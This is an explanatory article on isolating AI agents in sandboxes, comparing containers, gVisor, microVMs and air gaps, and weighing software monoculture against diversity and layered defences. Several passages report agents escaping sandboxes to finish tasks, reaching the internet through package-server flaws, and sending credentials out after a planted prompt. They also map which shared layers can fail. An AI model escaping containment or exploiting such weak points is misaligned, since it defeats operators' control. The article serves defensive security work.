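# Shared software in AI containment: monoculture risk, diversity and independent layers

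## How AI systems are isolated and what they share

AI containment means running an AI system so that it can reach only the files, machines and networks its operator intends. It mostly concerns agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser over many steps to finish a task. Engineers build the confined environment, called a sandbox, largely from software that is older than the agents: the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and networking), the virtualisation layer inside that kernel, a few programs that start containers, and Kubernetes, which distributes work over many machines. So many operators use these same components that one flaw could, in principle, open many sandboxes at once. Engineers disagree about whether operators should run different software, share one heavily maintained stack, or rely on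 several independent defences around each agent.

### Why operators confine agents

An agent that writes software needs a working computer. In an August 2026 technical report on a security incident in its research systems, OpenAI wrote that before the incident, each agent run had a separate container with a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. The company controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Some training and testing workloads were meant to run without internet access, while others needed limited browsing or package downloads. Commercial products have similar needs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* covers the claude.ai chat service, which runs code on Anthropic's servers, and two agents that work on the user's machine, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

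Security engineers treat the code that agents run as untrusted, even when the agent is working for an authorised user. The usual reason, given in *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* in the trade publication Cloud Native Now, is that an agent may write a program, install packages for it and run it within one session, whereas people can review a conventional application's dependencies and permissions before they deploy it. An agent may also look for another route when something blocks it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to the user of an operating system, an untrusted actor whose every action the surrounding software has to mediate.

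Anthropic's figures on human supervision, the obvious alternative, are discouraging. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission requests. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. Filters on the model's behaviour had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in such a case. Its models have also escaped a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved.

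The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts these limits along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use), host (whether the model can escape to or damage the machine that runs it) and network (which outside systems the model can reach). The isolation stack, meaning all the software and hardware that keeps a confined program from reaching anything else, enforces the host and network limits.

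### One command, layer by layer

Suppose an agent issues a command to download and run a package. The model that chose the command usually runs outside the sandbox, and only the command enters it. With every layer in place, the command would pass through the steps below, though many operators leave some out.

An orchestrator places sandboxes on machines, and Kubernetes is the dominant one. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster consists of a control plane, which runs the management software, and worker nodes, which run tenants' workloads in units called pods. A newer component, Agent Sandbox, gives each agent a single-container environment with its own stable network name; according to Kubernetes (2026), it can shut down an idle environment and later resume it where it stopped. The orchestrator separates workloads by name, permission and machine, but they all share the control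 plane. Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-tenancy security* calls Kubernetes a single-tenant system for this reason, and warns that an attacker who gains control of one host can read every secret mounted there and may move on through the cluster. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* tells providers never to share a cluster between tenants, though it allows the virtual machines running several control planes to share physical servers.

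On the chosen node, the container runtime sets up the container using kernel namespaces, which give a group of processes its own view of files, processes and network, and control groups, which cap the group's memory and processor time. It can also install a filter on system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. All containers on the node usually depend on the same runtime software, which has to run before any stronger sandbox exists. According to its own documentation, gVisor, a project that supplies one such sandbox, cannot help if a flaw in containerd, a widely used runtime component, causes a container to start without gVisor.

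When the package runs, it makes system calls. In a virtual machine, those calls go to a guest kernel that serves only this sandbox. A hostile program that takes over the guest kernel controls everything inside the virtual machine, including any security controls the guest enforces. Anthropic designed Claude Cowork with that possibility in mind. Two of its six isolation mechanisms sit outside the guest kernel and would keep working even if an agent had full administrative control inside it. The other four would not, and Anthropic kept them minimal.

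The hypervisor is the layer of software below the guest that runs virtual machines and separates them from the host. On Linux it has two parts. KVM, a component of the host kernel, uses the processor's virtualisation features to isolate the guest's memory and instructions. A virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host, supplies the guest with a disk, a network card and any other devices it needs. Each virtual machine has its own running copy of the monitor, but the copies contain the same code, and all virtual machines on the host share one KVM.

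The host kernel manages the real memory, disks and network cards, so every sandbox on the machine depends on it, as do most of the tools that monitor the sandboxes. They all share the processor too. A program can sometimes infer another program's data from traces the other leaves in the processor's caches, a kind of leak called a side channel. gVisor's *Security Model* cites L1TF, a processor flaw that could expose one virtual machine's data to another on the same core, and leaves defence against such flaws to the host and the hardware. NVIDIA lists leaks through the processor cache among the attacks that a hypervisor should guard against.

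Egress control is the set of rules and gateways that determine what a confined program may reach over the network. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that sells sandboxes for agents, runs its firewall on the host, where code inside the sandbox cannot modify it. For tenants who run untrusted code, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends both strict network policies and a stronger sandbox around the pod.

One gateway often serves many sandboxes, which makes it a shared component like the kernel. In OpenAI's research environment, the containers fetched packages from an internal service, Artifactory, and many workloads used one credential for it. In July 2026, the agents reached the internet mainly through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI's isolation depended on this package server, even though it may not look like part of an isolation stack. Anthropic had a similar, smaller incident.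 Its hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held up, but a proxy that Anthropic had written itself let a user's files be sent to an outsider's account because the destination was on the approved list.

### Four designs compared

The trusted computing base of a sandbox is every component that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. Operators choose mainly among four designs, which differ in how much of that base a hostile program can interact with directly and how much of it neighbouring sandboxes share.

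| Design | What receives the program's system calls | Trusted computing base | Common to neighbours on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's Linux kernel | Container runtime, host kernel, processor | All of it |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor's own kernel, one copy per sandbox | Container runtime, gVisor, a restricted part of the host kernel, processor | All but the running copy of gVisor |
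| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata Containers) | A guest Linux kernel, one per sandbox | Runtime or launcher, virtual machine monitor, KVM and the rest of the host kernel that the monitor uses, processor | All but the guest kernel and the running copy of the monitor |
| Physically separate machine | That machine's kernel | Network gateways and anything people carry in or out | No neighbours |

Egress control belongs in the base of all four wherever the sandbox has a network connection.

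A program in an ordinary container still makes system calls to the host kernel. Filters can restrict those calls, but according to gVisor's documentation, they have to fit the particular workload, and a general configuration ends up allowing most of the kernel's functions. Narrow filters suit agents poorly because nobody knows in advance which programs an agent will install.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its central component, the Sentry, is a new implementation of the Linux system-call interface in Go, a programming language that rules out the most common class of memory errors. When a program in the sandbox asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and answers; the host kernel never receives the request. Other requests do require help from the host, such as waiting for another process, and for these the Sentry makes a call of its own from a short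 permitted list. Linux features that the Sentry lacks are unavailable to the program. An attacker would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host kernel, which have no code in common, and the project considers it unlikely that both contain identical flaws. That is an argument from design by gVisor's own developers, and a reasonable one, but it is not a measurement.

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020) compared how much host kernel code ran under ordinary containers, gVisor and Firecracker. Both gVisor and Firecracker caused substantially more kernel code to run than native Linux did, and gVisor exercised largely the same code as ordinary containers, though at different frequencies. The study counted code that ran, which is not necessarily code an attacker can steer, because gVisor's Sentry makes its own requests to the host instead of passing on the program's. Still, the result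 is a reason not to assume that either design removes the host kernel from the trusted computing base.

MicroVMs are virtual machines with few devices and little overhead. AWS designed Firecracker to include only what a small, secure virtual machine needs, and by the project's own figures a Firecracker microVM boots in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Kata Containers runs a pod's containers inside a microVM and supports four virtual machine monitors: QEMU, written in C, and Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and Dragonball, all written in Rust. On Linux, all four use KVM. The guest and host kernels are both Linux, so they are not independently written and can share flaws. A shared flaw does not necessarily let a program escape, because the program cannot send system calls directly to the host.

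Opinions differ on which of these boundaries is stronger. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* recommends Kata for the "strongest security boundary", and gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines the gold standard, though they use far more resources. The gVisor project also warns that device emulation in the host kernel can be more complex than a simple system call, and that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system more secure. Security also depends heavily on what the operator puts around the boundary. Vercel runs the customer's code in a container, the container in a Firecracker microVM, and the microVM on a server that Vercel rents whole. Only the microVM and the host's firewall count as security boundaries. In August 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million in rewards for escapes, but excluded escapes from the container that reached only the guest system.

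A physically separate machine isn't shared with other workloads, so a program that defeats its kernel gains only that machine, provided no network connects it to others. "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump," Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture said in CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. An air gap is the absence of any network connection, which is difficult to achieve in practice because the sandbox needs access to the model. Anthropic asks outside testers to permit one connection from the sandbox, to the interface through which the model runs. A true air gap would rule that out, so the operator would have to keep the model inside the gap as well, and for a large model that means isolating a whole cluster. Software packages would have to be brought in by hand or installed from a local copy.

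Switching between designs can be easy. On Kubernetes, a single setting selects gVisor or Kata for a sandbox. The setting changes only the layer between the orchestrator and the Linux host, which both stay the same.

### Monoculture, diversity and layers

A software monoculture exists when many systems depend on the same software, so that one flaw affects them all. A common-mode failure occurs when several components fail together from one shared cause. A monoculture involves many systems, but a common-mode failure can happen across a thousand companies or inside one server. Edera, a company that sells isolation software, described a single-server example in a 2026 post for CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. A single flaw in a node's kernel can expose every container on the node and can also keep the security monitors, which run on the same kernel, from detecting the attack. Edera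 has a commercial interest in this problem, but the mechanism is not in dispute. The shared cause can also be a shared password, a mistaken configuration or one administrator's account.

Two different measures are both called diversity. Implementation diversity across companies means that one company uses gVisor, another Kata with KVM, and a third something else, so that a flaw in one product does not affect the others. Independent layers within one company mean that an attacker who breaks one defence faces another that does not share its flaw, credential or operator. People confuse the two partly because one product can serve both purposes. gVisor is an alternative to Kata when different companies choose differently, and a layer when one company runs it inside a virtual machine.

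Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. If all ten run the same software and a flaw in it is the only danger, there is a 1% chance that all ten are breached and a 99% chance that none is. If they run ten unrelated products, the chance that all are breached becomes negligible, but the chance that at least one is breached rises to about 9.6%. The expected number of breaches is 0.1 a year in both cases. Running different products limits how many operators are breached at once, but it doesn't protect the customers of an operator that is breached.

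Layered defences reduce the chance of an individual breach. If two defences each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If a tenth of each defence's failures instead come from a cause that defeats both, the chance of a breach is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so improving either defence separately would hardly reduce it.

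AI companies have mostly turned to layers of protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that, in the evaluations where its models had reached real outside systems, the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. The company has since added real-time monitoring and moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. The number of layers does not establish whether they are independent in the sense the arithmetic requires, which depends on the particular installation.

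How much diversity across operators lowers the chance of one catastrophic breach depends on whether the catastrophe requires many sandboxes to fail together or only one, and on whether different products fail separately. The benefit of layers depends on how often a single cause defeats several of them.

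## The case for running different software

The case for software diversity is older than AI agents, and its best-known statement is about Microsoft Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of one operating system had become a danger to national security. They cited a market estimate that Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

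### From uniformity to cascading failure

Geer and his co-authors reasoned that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in two ways. It can hit a machine that is unique and indispensable, such as the one that handles emergency calls. A society knows where those machines are and can assign its best people to protect them. An attack can also spread by itself from one ordinary machine to the next, which they called cascade failure. No experts guard ordinary machines, and in 2003 their number was growing fastest among people with no technical training.

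Attacks spread easily among uniform machines because the attacker does not have to guess what the next one runs. Nimda and Slammer were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and they moved fast because nearly all the computers they reached had the same flaws. Spare machines protect well against random faults such as a failed disk, but an attack that can reach the first machine can also reach an identical spare. Geer and colleagues concluded that the protection against a cascade is to run more than one kind of system, as a farmer grows more than one crop.

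Uniformity would matter less if the common software had few flaws. The paper argued that Windows had many because it was so complex. It used a rule of thumb that complexity rises with the square of the amount of code. Estimates at the time gave Microsoft's operating systems four to six times as much code as their competitors, so the paper told readers to assume 15 to 35 times as many flaws. It did not count any flaws, and the figure is only as reliable as the rule of thumb. The paper's point about patches is more convincing. Repairs to very complex software tend to introduce new faults, so careful users wait before installing them. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days. Many home users could not keep up, and operators of critical infrastructure did not dare to patch casually. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm had been available for six months when the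 worm struck.

Lock-in kept users from leaving. People needed Microsoft Office to exchange documents with other Office users, and Office kept most of them on Windows. Microsoft also tied its applications closely to the operating system through undocumented interfaces, so that competitors could not replace one part. The paper argued that this directly harmed security, because programmers take less care over a module that they expect to communicate only with their own company's software.

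Geer's shorter article, *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), added an argument about cost. A farm with a single crop needs more and more fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance to keep the crop alive. Geer wrote that the equivalent hidden subsidy in computing is the labour of system administrators. Dave Aucsmith replied in the same publication that diversity has costs too.

*CyberInsecurity* mostly proposed remedies for lock-in. It called for Microsoft to publish its interfaces, offer Office on many platforms and agree common specifications with other companies. It opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies and leave users' software as uniform as before. It also proposed that users be able to sue when security flaws harmed them. For governments and critical industries, it proposed that no operating system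 exceed 50% of the installed base, and it said this rule would make the monoculture risk moot.

That last claim is too strong, as a simple epidemic model shows. Suppose each infected machine reaches ten others at random before someone disconnects it. If 94% of machines have the flaw, each infection at first causes about nine more. Under a 50% cap, it causes five, and the worm still spreads through nearly all of the vulnerable half. The outbreak dies out by itself only if fewer than one machine in ten has the flaw. Attackers can also combine flaws. Nimda could use any of five, and a worm could exploit one in each of two operating systems. But the cap would still leave half the machines running after an attack on one system, a large benefit for a country that needs some of its hospitals and banks to keep working.

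Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @Stake, a security consultancy, over the report. According to EDRi, a European digital rights association, the company said it dismissed him because he had not obtained its approval to release a report that contradicted its views. Schneier called the dismissal "very sad" in Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics*. The same article suggested that the authors had undermined their independence by working with the report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The trade group had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, but maintained that the authors had reached their conclusions on their own.

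### Varying each copy of one program

Geer's remedy requires somebody to write and maintain a second product. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) had already proposed a kind of diversity that takes less work, based on an analogy with biology. Fire and disease do more damage in an ecosystem dominated by a few species, and a species with little genetic variety is prone to health problems. Each vertebrate also has its own set of immune defences, which helps keep an infection from spreading through the whole population. But computer manufacturers turn out identical copies, so an attack written for one machine is likely to work on thousands.

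If attackers had to tailor each intrusion to one machine, most machines would not be worth attacking, and the few valuable ones could have stronger protection. Bain, Faatz and colleagues likewise wrote in *Diversity as a Defense Strategy in Information Systems* that a homogeneous environment lets attackers concentrate their effort on a few types of system.

Forrest and colleagues noticed that computers are more alike than they need to be. A programming language defines what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory the program keeps its data. Developers usually settle these details once, and every copy inherits them. The researchers proposed randomising them. They modified a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of unused space to some blocks of working memory. The extra space disrupted a known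 attack on a Linux printing program, because the attack depended on exact distances in memory. The two programs they timed ran at almost the same speed as before. The test covered only one attack on one program, but it showed that the idea could work without a second development team.

Address randomisation, which applies the same principle, is now standard in the major operating systems. Each time a program starts, the system puts its code and data in random memory locations, so an attacker cannot rely on addresses learned from another copy. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble code in this way. Geer felt "total vindication" at the company's new direction, according to *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (Naraine, 2006). However, Vista's diversity was the kind Forrest had proposed, and it did nothing to reduce Microsoft's market share.

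Randomisation gives each copy of a program a secret, such as its memory layout. This stops attacks that need the secret, unless the attacker can learn or guess it, but every copy still contains the original mistake, so an attack that does not need the secret works on all of them. Forrest and colleagues accepted this limit. They wrote that many security holes lie entirely within the behaviour that the programming language defines, and that random variation outside that behaviour cannot remove them. Copies of one virtual machine monitor may therefore have different memory layouts but share the same logic error.

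Supporters of separately written software can point to three later failures in which one fault affected very many systems. Address randomisation would not have prevented any of them.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a software library that other programs include to encrypt connections to websites, mail servers and many other services. On 7 April 2014 its maintainers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed, which let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. Those parts could contain passwords and the private keys that websites use to prove their identity. Randomising memory addresses would not have stopped the leak, because the server itself sent the data out, regardless of where it was stored in memory.

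Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted websites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. The range is wide because the researchers began scanning two days after disclosure, when many operators had already patched. They got the upper figure by counting sites that still supported the affected feature and ran a web server known to use OpenSSL. They got the lower one from older survey data, counting only sites with other features introduced in the same version of OpenSSL. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable.

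The shared component was easy to overlook. Apache and Nginx are competing web servers with different code, but both commonly relied on OpenSSL, so a company that ran both for diversity would still have been vulnerable on both. The researchers also identified 74 groups of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls and security cameras.

Operators of the 500 most popular sites had all patched within 48 hours of disclosure. Across the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable at that point, and 3.1% were still vulnerable on 4 June, almost two months after disclosure. Patching did not secure private keys that might already have leaked. Among sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% had their certificates, the documents that vouch for those keys, replaced within the next month. In 14% of those cases the operator kept the same private key, so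 the new certificate gave no protection if that key had leaked.

Other implementations of the encryption software already existed in 2014. GnuTLS, NSS and several other libraries either rejected the harmful request or did not support the feature at all, and Microsoft's web server, IIS, was not vulnerable. Sites that relied on this software for encryption escaped. This is good evidence that using different products can limit the reach of a flaw, although some other sites may have escaped only because they ran an old version of OpenSSL. Whether independently written programs always fail separately is a different question, which has to be tested by experiment. Durumeric and colleagues also found 195 vulnerable sites that appeared to use IIS, and explained that some operators had placed separate encryption equipment, which had the flaw, in front of the server.

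A single company would have gained less from using two libraries. If all its servers held the same private key, a leak from those running OpenSSL would have let an attacker impersonate the whole site. The second library would mainly have given the company something to switch to during the repair.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a component that records what a Java program is doing. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it, usually called Log4Shell, that let outsiders run their own code on affected machines. The volunteers who maintain Log4j had accepted the feature that caused it in 2013. The feature worked as its contributors had designed it, so randomising each copy's memory layout would not have stopped attackers from using it.

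The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) described security staff around the world trying to find and protect hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices. The board was a government panel of officials and industry experts that studied major incidents. Google (2021) first counted 35,863 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java components, or more than 8% of the total. The count fell to just over 17,000, about 4%, after Log4j's maintainers clarified that only one of its two main parts contained the flaw. Even 4% is high for this collection, where the average security notice affects 2% of packages and the median notice less than 0.1%.

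Most of those packages depended on Log4j only indirectly, through other components. In its original count, Google found that the flaw was usually at least five levels down. Maintainers at each level generally had to wait for a fix to be published at the level below, and Java's conventions often required them to request the new version explicitly. By 19 December, a quarter of the affected packages had a fixed version available.

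Organisations had even more difficulty because nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "a decade or longer". It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and by July 2022 it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. It cautioned that no authoritative source tracked exploitation, so poor records may partly explain these findings.

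Java programmers had alternatives to Log4j, including a logger in Java's own standard library. If they had split more evenly among these loggers, fewer programs would have contained this flaw. But the customers who had to clean up could not have arranged that. Buying five products from five suppliers may not spread a company's risk, because all five may include Log4j several levels down. Diversity helps such a company only if it can find out what its products contain. Moving to an older version of Log4j was not safe either. By the end of December, researchers looking closely at Log4j had reported four more flaws, one of them in the 1.2 series.

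### The CrowdStrike update

The third case involved no attacker. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs partly inside the kernel on Windows so that it can watch everything on the machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company sent out a new configuration file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and the machines that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike corrected the file 78 minutes later, but by then millions of machines were restarting over and over, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Microsoft put the number at about 8.5 million, which was less than 1% of all Windows devices but included machines at hospitals and airlines.

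CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a new file that told Falcon to examine a 21st input value when Falcon supplied only 20. Several rounds of testing had all missed the problem because the test data accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to look for it. A separate checking program approved the file because it also expected 21 values. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online, and the remaining 1% or so was within the normal weekly variation.

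Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. If an organisation had run a different security product on half its Windows machines, that half would have kept working too. Whether that would have been enough depends on the work. An airline can keep moving slowly with half its check-in desks, but a hospital's record system may be of little use if the database is on the half that failed.

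The incident also shows that overall market share is a poor measure of this risk. A product on less than 1% of Windows devices would be far below Geer's 50% limit in the market as a whole, yet its failure disrupted services around the world. A cap would have to apply to each critical industry separately, as Geer and his co-authors proposed, and cover far more than operating systems.

CrowdStrike's remedy was to release updates in stages. Each new file now goes to a small group of machines first, and to others only if those machines keep working. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they install these updates. Staged release gives a single product some of the benefit of diversity, because for a time most machines run something different from the test group. It works well against mistakes that cause immediate crashes, but would have done little against Heartbleed,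 which went unnoticed in working software for about two years, or Log4Shell, which went unnoticed for more than seven.

### How far the comparison with AI isolation goes

AI sandboxes have hidden common components much like those in the three failures. Kata's four virtual machine monitors all depend on KVM, just as Apache and Nginx both used OpenSSL. Switching from one monitor to another protects an operator against flaws in the first monitor but not against flaws in KVM. An operator can also repeat CrowdStrike's mistake on a smaller scale by sending one configuration file to all its hosts at once. If the hosts crashed, their agents would stay confined, but a faulty update that silently disabled a network filter could release every agent behind it.

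The most important difference is who can reach the flaw. Anyone can connect to a public web server, and attempts to exploit Heartbleed began within a day of its disclosure and came from almost 700 sources. Only code running inside an isolation boundary can reach a flaw in it. In a company's internal research sandbox, that code is the company's own agents and whatever programs or instructions they have taken in from outside. A cloud service that rents sandboxes to the public is closer to the web server, because anyone with an account can put code inside one. Agents also add another kind of uniformity, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and copies that meet the same obstacle may well try the same way around it.

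A cascade needs both a common flaw and a path from one victim to the next. Slammer had a path because its victims were on the open internet. A program that takes over its host can reach the other programs on that host, but to reach a second company's agents it would need a network connection to that company and a way to get code into its sandboxes. Two companies with identical software may have no such connection. In that case, the main risk of a breach at both is that separate attackers, or separate agents, use the same flaw before either company has patched it.

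The lock-in part of Geer's argument applies least well to AI containment. Linux, KVM and Kubernetes are open source, and their interfaces are public. Switching sandboxes is often easy already, so a rule forcing a supplier to publish its interfaces would change little. Any lack of diversity must have other causes, such as the cost of maintaining a second stack.

Geer's division of risks also limits what his argument implies for AI. A sandbox around a company's most capable unreleased model is closer to the emergency-call computer than to one of millions of home machines, because it is valuable, there are few like it, and its owner knows where it is. Geer recommended replication and defence in depth, or layers, for targets of that kind, and platform diversity for cascades.

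## The case for one common, well-maintained stack

Dave Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, answered Geer in the second of the two 2003 articles published as *Monoculture*. He argued that companies standardise on particular hardware and software because this makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain. A company with custom applications would have to redevelop them for every extra platform, and its systems would become far more complex. Airlines also standardise their aircraft to lower costs, even though a single design defect could then ground the whole fleet.

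Geer could accept all of this and reply that the protection is worth it. Other critics went further and claimed that one stack maintained by experts is also safer than several.

### Expertise against variety

In *monocultures are for potatoes, not computers*, Lipner and Schmidt likened computers to fleets of trucks or aircraft. They wrote that maintainers can change computers within days, whereas a farmer cannot alter a potato when a new disease arrives. They wanted operators with deep knowledge of one platform rather than staff "equally inexpert on a variety of platforms". Both were security managers at Microsoft, so they had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

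Bruce Schneier co-authored Geer's report, and in 2006 he still described monoculture as cheaper but less secure, as Naraine reported. By 2010 his view had shifted. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) argued that one operating system locked down by experts was much safer than two managed by people with less expertise. He also argued that a network is about as secure as its weakest component, so each additional product gives attackers another chance. He still called monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to invest in the infrastructure that people already had.

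That essay was half of an exchange with Marcus Ranum, a security consultant who had criticised the monoculture argument since 2003. Ranum mainly argued that computers with the same software still differ in their patches, settings and firewalls. Schneier conceded this, and noted that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. In a message to a mailing list for firewall specialists, Ranum (2005) called the concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous" and cited the many versions of Linux as evidence that variety drives up administration costs.

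Accidental variety of this kind protects AI sandboxes less than it protected home computers. An operator that starts thousands of sandboxes from one template gives them all the same patches and settings, and usually the same firewall. Two companies that both use Firecracker may still differ in these ways.

Ranum also gave a farming example in CRN's *Security Guru*, a 2004 Associated Press report. He said that planting three strains of corn offers insurance against some diseases, but without a fence the deer will eat all three. This is an argument against relying on diversity alone, but it does not favour a single strain, because a farmer can plant three and also build the fence.

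Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) accepted Ranum's conclusion for different reasons. Attackers had broken into systems every week for 15 years, and the internet had carried on because companies were good at restoring their data and patching the holes. Software from small suppliers also had flaws. The point about recovery is weaker for AI containment. A company can rebuild a server from a backup, but it can't take back data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once an outsider has copied them.

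Several critics doubted that anyone could achieve enough diversity to matter. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, told the Associated Press that adding Linux would merely create a "duoculture". In a 2004 debate with Geer, reported in eWeek's *security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*, Charney pointed out that the Slammer worm had slowed the internet by infecting a tiny fraction of 1% of machines. By that standard, he said, the world would need millions of operating systems. Bradner (2004) thought it nearly impossible to find more than three, and called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant".

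Slammer did that damage by flooding a network that everyone shared, so it is a poor guide to flaws that harm only the machines that have them. Even a second product limits the damage from such flaws. Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* cites research by Sean Gorman of George Mason University in which the danger rose sharply once one platform reached 43% of the machines in contact with each other. If a threshold that high applied generally, three products with equal shares would be enough, but the threshold depends on how fast an attack spreads. Bradner's complaint about supply does apply to AI, because most virtual machine monitors for Linux share KVM.

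In a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, Cowan (2003) explained why running different systems side by side protects less well against attackers than against random faults. Random faults seldom strike two different systems at once, but an intelligent attacker can defeat both with about twice the effort. Running both also costs the defender about twice as much, so neither side gains. Cowan assumes that the defender pays for a second product. Randomising each copy of one product is much cheaper, and two other researchers based their case for uniformity on that difference in cost.

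### Attacks that diversity does not stop

In 2007 the US Air Force was about to require virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers, and its chief information office asked a group of experts about the risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote the group's workshop report, which forms the body of Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). They sorted attacks by whose mistake the attacker exploits.

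A configuration attack exploits a mistake by the administrator or user who set up the system. Diversity makes these attacks easier, because when every machine has its own settings, at least one is probably misconfigured. Secure settings are hard to get right, so Birman and Schneider wanted experts to build one configuration and lock it down for everyone.

A technology attack exploits an error by the people who wrote the software. For these attacks, the authors agreed with Geer that uniformity makes the damage worse. They recommended automated diversity, the kind of randomisation that Forrest had proposed and Microsoft had just put into Windows Vista. They acknowledged that it works only with some probability and typically turns a takeover into a crash, which is little help to a military commander who needs the system to keep running.

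A trust attack exploits the network designer's assumption that certain machines can rely on each other. An attacker who takes over one machine in such a group can use it to reach the rest. If the group runs five kinds of software, the attacker can enter through the weakest. Birman and Schneider recommended giving each machine only the permissions it needs.

Geer calculated that if one infection spreads through a whole company of 5,000 computers, the company is more likely than not to go down once each computer's own risk of infection exceeds about 1 in 7,200. He had identical machines in mind, but the result is the same for a company with many kinds of software if the infection spreads through trust between machines.

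*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concludes from the way attackers react that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence. According to the workshop report, attackers use the easiest method available, which the participants believed was exploiting bad configuration. Once a standard configuration closes that route, attackers turn to flaws in the software, so randomisation must already be in place to defend against them. The belief about configuration is the weak point, because the participants had no data on how common each kind of attack was. They suggested that the National Security Agency might check.

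The incidents of 2026 give some support to Birman and Schneider's scheme. A second brand of hypervisor would not have corrected the configuration that let Anthropic's models reach outside systems. The escape through OpenAI's package server was a technology attack, but many workloads there shared a credential, which is the sort of trust that worried Birman and Schneider.

They did not approve of every shared component, and advised caution about putting many servers under one virtual machine manager (hypervisor), because an attacker who took it over would control all of them. They also described successful technical standards as monocultures. If a standard's design is unsafe, every faithful implementation has the problem, however differently programmers write it. gVisor, for example, has to reproduce the Linux system-call interface.

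### One security team, one stack or three

A security team has a fixed number of hours. In *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003), RedMonk noted that a company that adds a second operating system has to watch for flaws in both, and asked how that made anyone more secure. Bill Sommerfeld similarly noted on a 2003 mailing list, under the heading *Monoculture*, that the more network protocols programmers have to implement, the less time they have to implement each one well.

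In an invented example, a team of six engineers works a total of 9,600 hours a year. Routine upkeep takes 2,400 hours for the first isolation stack and 1,800 for each additional one, because some of the knowledge carries over. The team spends its remaining time on review and testing. Maintainers publish fixes for six serious flaws a year in each stack. The team takes two days to install a fix if it knows one stack well, and four if it divides its attention among three. With three stacks, each runs a third of the machines.

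| | One stack | Three stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of routine upkeep | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Hours of review and testing for each stack | 7,200 | 1,200 |
| Fixes to install in a year | 6 | 18 |
| Days a year that an average machine waits for a fix | 12 | 24 |
| Days a year when at least one stack is waiting | 12 | About 67 |
| Days a year when every machine is waiting | 12 | About 0.1 |

The last two rows assume that the three stacks' flaws appear at unrelated times. Compared with a single stack, each of the three gets a sixth of the scrutiny, and an attacker who needs only one way in has more than five times as many days to use a published flaw, though an attacker who needs every machine at once has almost no days to do so.

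The average wait doubles only because of the assumption about slower patching. If the team could still install every fix in two days, an average machine would wait 12 days a year under either plan. A company with three stacks could also move its most sensitive work off the affected one until the fix was installed, if it had spare capacity. Few operators do all this work themselves, since the developers of Linux, gVisor and Firecracker review their own code and a cloud provider may install the fixes. The example best fits a company that has heavily modified its stack or written parts of it, as Anthropic did with its proxy.

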